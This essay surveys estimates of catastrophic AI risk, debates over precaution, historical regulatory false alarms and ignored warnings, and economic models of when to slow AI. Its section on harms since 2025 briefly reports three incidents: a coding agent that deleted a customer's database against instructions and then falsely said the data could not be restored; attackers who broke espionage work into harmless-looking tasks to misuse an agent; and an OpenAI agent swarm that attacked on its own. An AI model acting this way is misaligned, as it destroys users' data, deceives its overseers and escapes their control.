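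Estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who attended an event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand, when asked a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. In a smaller project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

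Prominent individuals' estimates tend towards the high end. Scher and colleagues quote Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 percent chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the most recent figures, which come from a panel of superforecasters and experts. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks. Superforecasters were at least as concerned as experts about smaller harms. They gave a 70 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, while experts gave 62 percent. Some forecasters expected such events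 to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

Saeri and colleagues obtained much higher estimates over a much shorter period. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes action. With practical efforts to reduce the risks, the number fell to five. But they count an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the 2026 panel's threshold is about 800 million deaths. Their estimates are therefore compatible with the panel's estimate of only a 1 percent chance by 2030, even with rapid progress.

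### Deciding with only a range

Some economists deny that probabilities are ever missing. Milton Friedman, following Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Phillips-Robins applies this to governments, arguing that a government that does nothing about a danger has in effect bet that acting was not worthwhile, and that it cannot avoid betting. He therefore considers deep uncertainty, his term for missing probabilities, an incoherent idea in policymaking, and thinks officials should improve their estimates if they are poor.

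Sunstein answers that someone could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labrador retrievers make about cars, strangers and strange noises, though the dogs may have no idea of the real odds. Similarly, you can bet on drawing a blue ball from an urn of blue and green balls in unknown proportions, but your bet is not evidence of the proportions.

This seems right and is compatible with part of what the economists say. In the original decision table, a government that averages outcomes and picks Pace over Ban acts as if the chance that AI is dangerous however it is built were below 7.4 percent. But the government may have no evidence for that number, and it might have picked Pace for another reason, such as doubts about enforcing a ban.

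Sunstein accepts, however, that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials who can't give a single probability can often give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, a situation called bounded uncertainty. The range is almost as useful as a known probability if it is narrow, and almost useless if it runs from 1 to 99 percent.

When regulators have only a range of estimates, they can use *break-even analysis* to work out how large the benefits must be to cover the costs. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, it should go ahead, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, banning a technology would be a mistake if its costs are $500 million and its benefits are between $600 million and $500 billion. But if costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion, the method gives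 no answer.

We can apply break-even analysis to the decision table, using the panel's 2 and 10 percent as a rough range for the chance of catastrophe. If pacing would prevent the danger, Pace beats Race once the chance exceeds about 1.8 percent. The whole range is above that, so Pace is the better choice. If the danger exists however AI is built, Ban beats Pace only above 7.4 percent. That falls inside the range, so we can't tell from break-even analysis which is better.

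The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent would not justify even Pace unless a catastrophe were more than about five times as bad as the table assumes. Many people would say that extinction is that bad.

### Scenarios and underwriters

All these methods assume that we know what might go wrong. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, argue that for the most advanced AI, we don't even have the list of possible disasters. People also tend to expect future disasters to resemble past ones. The proposed remedy is a repeated process that combines fiction with insurance:

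1. A team writes detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, including what would cause them and what might limit the damage.
2. Insurance underwriters, working independently of the writers, estimate how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates into an overall picture of the risk, and the teams then refine the scenarios or write new ones.

The model is an existing American terrorism insurance programme. In 2024, its administrators asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

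In a simple version of the mathematics, disasters occur at random at some average rate, and each causes a random loss. The total loss up to time *t* is the sum of the individual losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of disasters so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If one kind of disaster happened once every 50 years on average and cost $200 billion each time, the average loss would be $4 billion a year. A government could compare that figure with the cost of preventing such disasters.

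Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to reduce both complacency and overreaction. A vague fear of AI can seem very likely to come true, but a writer has to explain how each step of a detailed story happens, and an underwriter may find some steps implausible. Keeping writers and underwriters separate also prevents people from setting the odds on their own stories.

The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, though, because insurers were asked what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it impossible to estimate the likelihood of extinction from AI, and underwriters have no more records of such an event than anyone else. The process looks more promising for disasters that insurers could survive, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

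### What each position needs from the numbers

Defenders of maximin recommend it mainly for cases where reliable probabilities are missing, so it would lose much of its support if such probabilities were available. Tokson argues that people can estimate the chance of extinction by multiplying probabilities, but also that regulators should use maximin because the risk is uncertain. He could avoid most of the tension between these claims by choosing maxmin expected utility, which uses a range of probabilities and still gives priority to the worst case within that range.

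Weak precaution has the opposite problem, because without probabilities a government can't show that a measure's expected benefits exceed its costs. Druzin and colleagues' narrower test of cost-effectiveness doesn't solve this, since officials would still need to know how much each measure reduces the risk. They could justify only measures worth adopting at any plausible level of risk. That would satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor but not people who want AI development to slow down.

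Writers who assign a burden of proof don't need probabilities, but they need a reason for placing the burden on one side. Price places it on people who dismiss the danger, because wrongly dismissing it could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on people who want restrictions, because a state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. It would also rule out restrictions on AI for as long as experts disagree.

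## What too much and too little precaution have cost

Where the burden of proof should fall depends partly on whether too much precaution does more damage than too little. Older technologies have a much longer record of both mistakes than AI does.

### False alarms

Critics of precaution often say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checked this by comparing 88 alleged false alarms with later science. It counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

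Four cases met both conditions. The US government had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 against a blight that did not return. In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, and in 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. It was also reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs.

About a third of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the rest, no regulator had acted, critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution could have created a new risk. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precaution.

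Four out of 88, or about 5 percent, is the share of critics' complaints that held up. It is not an error rate for precautionary rules, which would require a sample of all such rules, including those nobody complained about. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects that the review called risks "real" on thin evidence. For example, it treated regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as known causes, which could make a nonexistent risk look real.

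If half of the unsettled cases proved harmless, and regulators had acted on all of those, the count would rise from four to nearly 20. The definition also leaves out harm caused by public fear without regulation. Fewer British parents vaccinated their children after a small study suggested a link between the measles vaccine and autism, but the case does not count because no regulator restricted the vaccine.

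A false positive can still be a reasonable decision. The swine flu vaccine programme began after soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Its budget was $135 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth paying for as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 percent. The pandemic never came, and the programme itself caused some deaths.

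One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger. Some other advisers thought distributing it would then take too long. *Pacing the Frontier*, which was signed by AI employees, similarly asks governments to develop the means of slowing AI without using them yet. The same objection applies to this proposal if the danger could arrive faster than governments can act.

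Another case in the review resembles Pace. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because they can form carcinogens in the body. Nitrites also prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, so the regulators instead required lower levels and an additive that stops the carcinogens from forming. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of these carcinogens. The approach worked because chemists understood the harm and could measure it in the product. Nobody can yet measure an AI model's chance of escaping control in that way.

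The review is a good reason not to accept critics' lists of regulatory blunders without checking them, but it is little help in estimating how often precaution against AI would be a mistake. Under its definition, a ban on AI would count as a false positive only once scientists were confident that the technology would have been harmless, and the ban might prevent them from gaining that confidence.

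### Ignored warnings

The best-known evidence of harm from too little precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, whose first volume, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies, including one on asbestos. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that breathing asbestos dust injured people. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and the European Environment Agency cites a forecast of 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years.

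In the chapter on asbestos, David Gee and Morris Greenberg cite an estimate that a Dutch ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders in building and compensation costs. Delay was especially harmful because mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, develops so slowly that many people had already breathed the dust before the damage was obvious. British deaths from the disease were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

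A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added cases such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan. It acknowledges that most cases in both volumes are false negatives. The first volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit false positives but found no suitable examples.

These cases show how much harm ignoring a warning can do, but not how often early warnings are right, since most were selected because the warning proved right. There may be far more ignored warnings that came to nothing, but they attract little interest.

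The lesson of asbestos applies best to AI harms that build up slowly, such as fraud and manipulation, where people are already being hurt and the total is hard to see. It applies less well to loss of control, because Deane was warning about harm that had already happened in factories, while warnings about superintelligence depend on arguments and on experiments with weaker systems.

The agency also suggests that one reason governments act too late is that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are spread out and come later. That is often true, but precaution can also harm people who go unnoticed.

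### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Critics of precaution often cite the retreat from nuclear power as excessive. Hansen and Tickner do not count the halt in US reactor construction as a false positive, partly because critics had ignored nuclear waste and construction costs. They add that the net harm of a mistaken rule depends on what replaces the thing it restricts. Japan provides an unusually good measurement of this.

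After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japan shut down its reactors, and all of them were offline by May 2012. Power companies burned more imported fossil fuel instead, and electricity prices rose. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) studied monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. Prices rose by 38 percent in the Tokyo region, which had relied heavily on nuclear power, and by about 15 percent in regions that had used little or none. The paper used this difference to test whether cold weather became deadlier where prices rose more.

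After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan shut down its nuclear plants and electricity prices rose. More people then died in cold weather, apparently because they used less heating. Neidell and colleagues estimate that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the cities they studied, which implies more than 4,500 nationwide. By comparison, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation.

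*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) calculates that higher prices account for only 10 to 30 percent of the fall in electricity use, and attributes much of the rest to government campaigns that urged people to save power. The government recommended setting air conditioners no cooler than 28°C and using fans instead where possible. The paper compares regions with different energy-saving targets and estimates that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, particularly on very hot days. Neidell and colleagues had found no such effect from higher prices in summer.

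The two studies therefore differ on the main cause and the number of deaths, but both suggest that the response to the accident killed far more people than its radiation. That doesn't settle whether closing the reactors was a mistake, because the 130 deaths come from an accident that had already happened and the closures could only prevent future ones. A fair comparison would weigh the deaths from more expensive or scarcer power against the chance of another accident multiplied by its likely death toll. Some of those deaths from expensive or scarce power could also have been avoided without restarting any reactors, for example by helping old people pay for heating.

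The Japanese case supports the general claim that precaution can kill people whom nobody notices at the time, but we can't use it to estimate how many people an AI ban would kill. Japan took away nearly a third of an electricity supply that people already depended on, while a waiting period for new AI models takes away nothing that people already have. The method also requires comparing regions that lost different amounts of a technology, which is impossible for a cure that advanced AI has yet to discover.

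### The six-month pause of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is the one famous call for precaution on AI that is old enough to look back on. The Future of Life Institute published the open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed it. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. During the pause, developers and outside experts were to write shared safety rules to ensure that systems were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard used in criminal courts.

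No leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk, who had signed, founded a new AI company the same year. Governments responded with milder measures. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November, and it and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models.

The letter also demanded that developers wait until they are confident that the effects of powerful AI "will be positive". Koh and Sanguanmoo judged this premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026. They add that we may still be some distance from needing any policy action, but they don't argue that precaution will never be needed.

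However, the pause should be judged by what people knew in 2023 and what would have been lost by pausing, not by what happened afterward. A driver who gets home safely without a seat belt was still right to consider wearing one. A six-month pause would have delayed the benefits of later models by at most about six months, unless it had become permanent. Amodei raised a stronger objection, that the models of 2023 were too weak for a pause to improve safety much.

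The letter was not a false positive by Hansen and colleagues' definition, because no government imposed the pause and scientists have not become confident that the danger was imaginary. It would belong among the alarms that no regulator acted on.

### Harms and near misses since 2025

The claim that more powerful systems have caused no significant harm can also be challenged. In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had told it to make no changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

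A more serious case came that autumn, when Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that hackers had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic believed the hackers were working for the Chinese state. They divided the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretended to be testing security. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded, although the agent sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work.

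In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company, after users made sexual images of real people with it. The European Union's ban on systems of this kind came later that year, after the victims had been harmed.

OpenAI has also published cases of its own agents misbehaving. A swarm of its agents carried out the attack that helped change Amodei's mind about pacing. No human attacker directed them, so the attack bears more directly on loss of control than hacking or fake images do.

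These incidents weaken the case for doing nothing, but they don't vindicate the 2023 letter. A pause that ended in September 2023 is unlikely to have prevented mistakes by agents built two years later, unless the safety rules written during it had lasted. People were also able to contain or repair much of the damage, as supporters of careful trials would predict. Advocates of stronger precaution can answer that the incidents became more worrying as the agents became more capable.

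### Learning from a catastrophe that has not happened

Bayes' rule, which Kaivanto's model uses for noisy evidence, can show how little a quiet record tells us. Suppose someone in 2023 thought there was a 10 percent chance that AI development would eventually end in catastrophe, and that if so, there was a 5 percent chance of the catastrophe coming within three years. After three years without one, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 percent. Hardly anyone who signed the 2023 letter expected the next generation of chatbots to kill everyone, so the survival of humanity since then says little against their view. (Nobody will ever be able to look back on a record that includes human extinction, either.)

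Near misses are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If incidents like those involving OpenAI's agents were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, observing them should raise the estimated probability of catastrophe from 10 to about 18 percent. If they were equally likely in both, the estimate should not change. Safe technologies also have accidents early on, and engineers learn from them, so it is difficult to say which assumption is right.

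Most people survived the losses caused by asbestos, swine flu and reactor closures, so anyone who wants to compare the cost of delaying AI with the cost of extinction has to use a model rather than these cases. At most, the cases show that governments take both too much and too little precaution, and that the victims of either error can be hard to see.

### Jones: growth against the risk of extinction

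The economist Charles Jones asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how long a society should keep using a technology that makes people richer but might kill them all. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. Society chooses when to switch it off, and consumption then stays at the level it has reached. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that the risk in this model is known, so society has nothing to learn by waiting.

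Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, c consumption and u(c) the value of a year of life at that level of consumption. Another year of AI adds g × c × u′(c) to the value of life, where u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. It also puts u(c) at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore continue as long as

g / δ > v(c), where v(c) = u(c) / [c × u′(c)].

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today. With growth g of 10 percent and risk δ of 1 percent, g/δ is 10, which is more than 6, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v(c) rises, and society should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

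How soon that happens depends on a number γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption is worth the same however rich they already are, and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If γ is 2, society stops after less than five years. The result is just as sensitive to the risk. At 2 percent a year, g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never start.

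Counting future generations at the same level of consumption does not change how much caution this model supports. Each future person would lose from extinction and gain from growth in the same proportion as people today, so their number cancels out. The important value judgment is how much it matters to make already rich people richer.

Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. Longer lives justify much more risk, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. The number of future people no longer simply cancels out of the calculation. If the population stays the same size, each person who lives longer takes the place of someone who would have been born later. Longer lives then benefit people alive today without adding any years of life overall, while extinction would also deprive later generations of their lives.

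### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopting slowly while learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that a new technology makes each industry that adopts it more productive but might cause a disaster. If a disaster comes, some industries cannot return to the old technology, so wide adoption makes the disaster worse. The longer society goes without a disaster, the more confident it can be that the technology is safe.

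Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance the technology is dangerous, and that if it is, the danger has a 30 percent chance of coming to light each year. After one year with no sign of danger, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 15 percent. After three such years it falls to 8 percent, and after five to 4 percent. Adoption should therefore start slowly, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that it should typically speed up over time.

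They also conclude that if the damage from a disaster is large and grows in proportion to a technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology *more slowly*, because more is at stake before society has learned whether it is safe. This contradicts the common argument that AI's potential is a reason to hurry. Companies will adopt too quickly if they don't pay for all the damage. A uniform tax across industries helps but generally isn't enough, because the danger differs between them.

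The model supports a form of Pace, but only if years without problems are evidence about the risk. That is plausible for banks or hospitals that use existing AI, because their problems tend to appear over time. It is much less plausible for superintelligence, since years without a disaster from weaker systems may be little evidence about the risk from a stronger one.

The main value judgment is that damage is a finite loss society can weigh against output. Future generations' welfare counts, but less the later it comes. At a discount rate of 4 percent a year, for example, a benefit a century from now has about a fiftieth of the weight of the same benefit today. Extinction is then little worse than the loss of the next few generations. Someone who thinks distant people matter equally would want slower adoption.

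### Bostrom: the cost of delay to people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a very different conclusion in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by counting only people who already exist. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

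Suppose people have an average of 40 years left, and superintelligence would let them live another 1,400, roughly what they could expect if they always had a healthy young adult's risk of dying. Building it raises their life expectancy as long as

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any chance of catastrophe below about 97 percent. The figure of 1,400 years does most of the work. If superintelligence only doubled the remaining 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable risk would be 50 percent, and if it added 10 years, 20 percent.

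But developers shouldn't necessarily launch immediately, because waiting might make the launch safer. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if safety research cuts that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Cutting it to 15 percent would easily justify the delay.

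Under many assumptions, Bostrom finds that the best strategy is to move quickly until the technology is almost ready and then pause briefly before full use. Giving extra weight to the worst-off people shortens the best delay further, since many of them have the least time left to live. Gan notes that a later pause can be worth more in Bostrom's model, and builds on the idea that safety research may become more productive as AI advances. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

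The restriction to existing people matters a great deal. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had argued that for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The later paper does not retract this, since it deliberately considers only what would be best for people alive now.

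Most people probably care about future generations to some extent, so neither answer applies to them. Even someone who cares only about the living need not favour rushing. Several signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence expect specialised AI to deliver the medical benefits. If it could cure ageing too, people alive today would have much less reason to risk building superintelligence.
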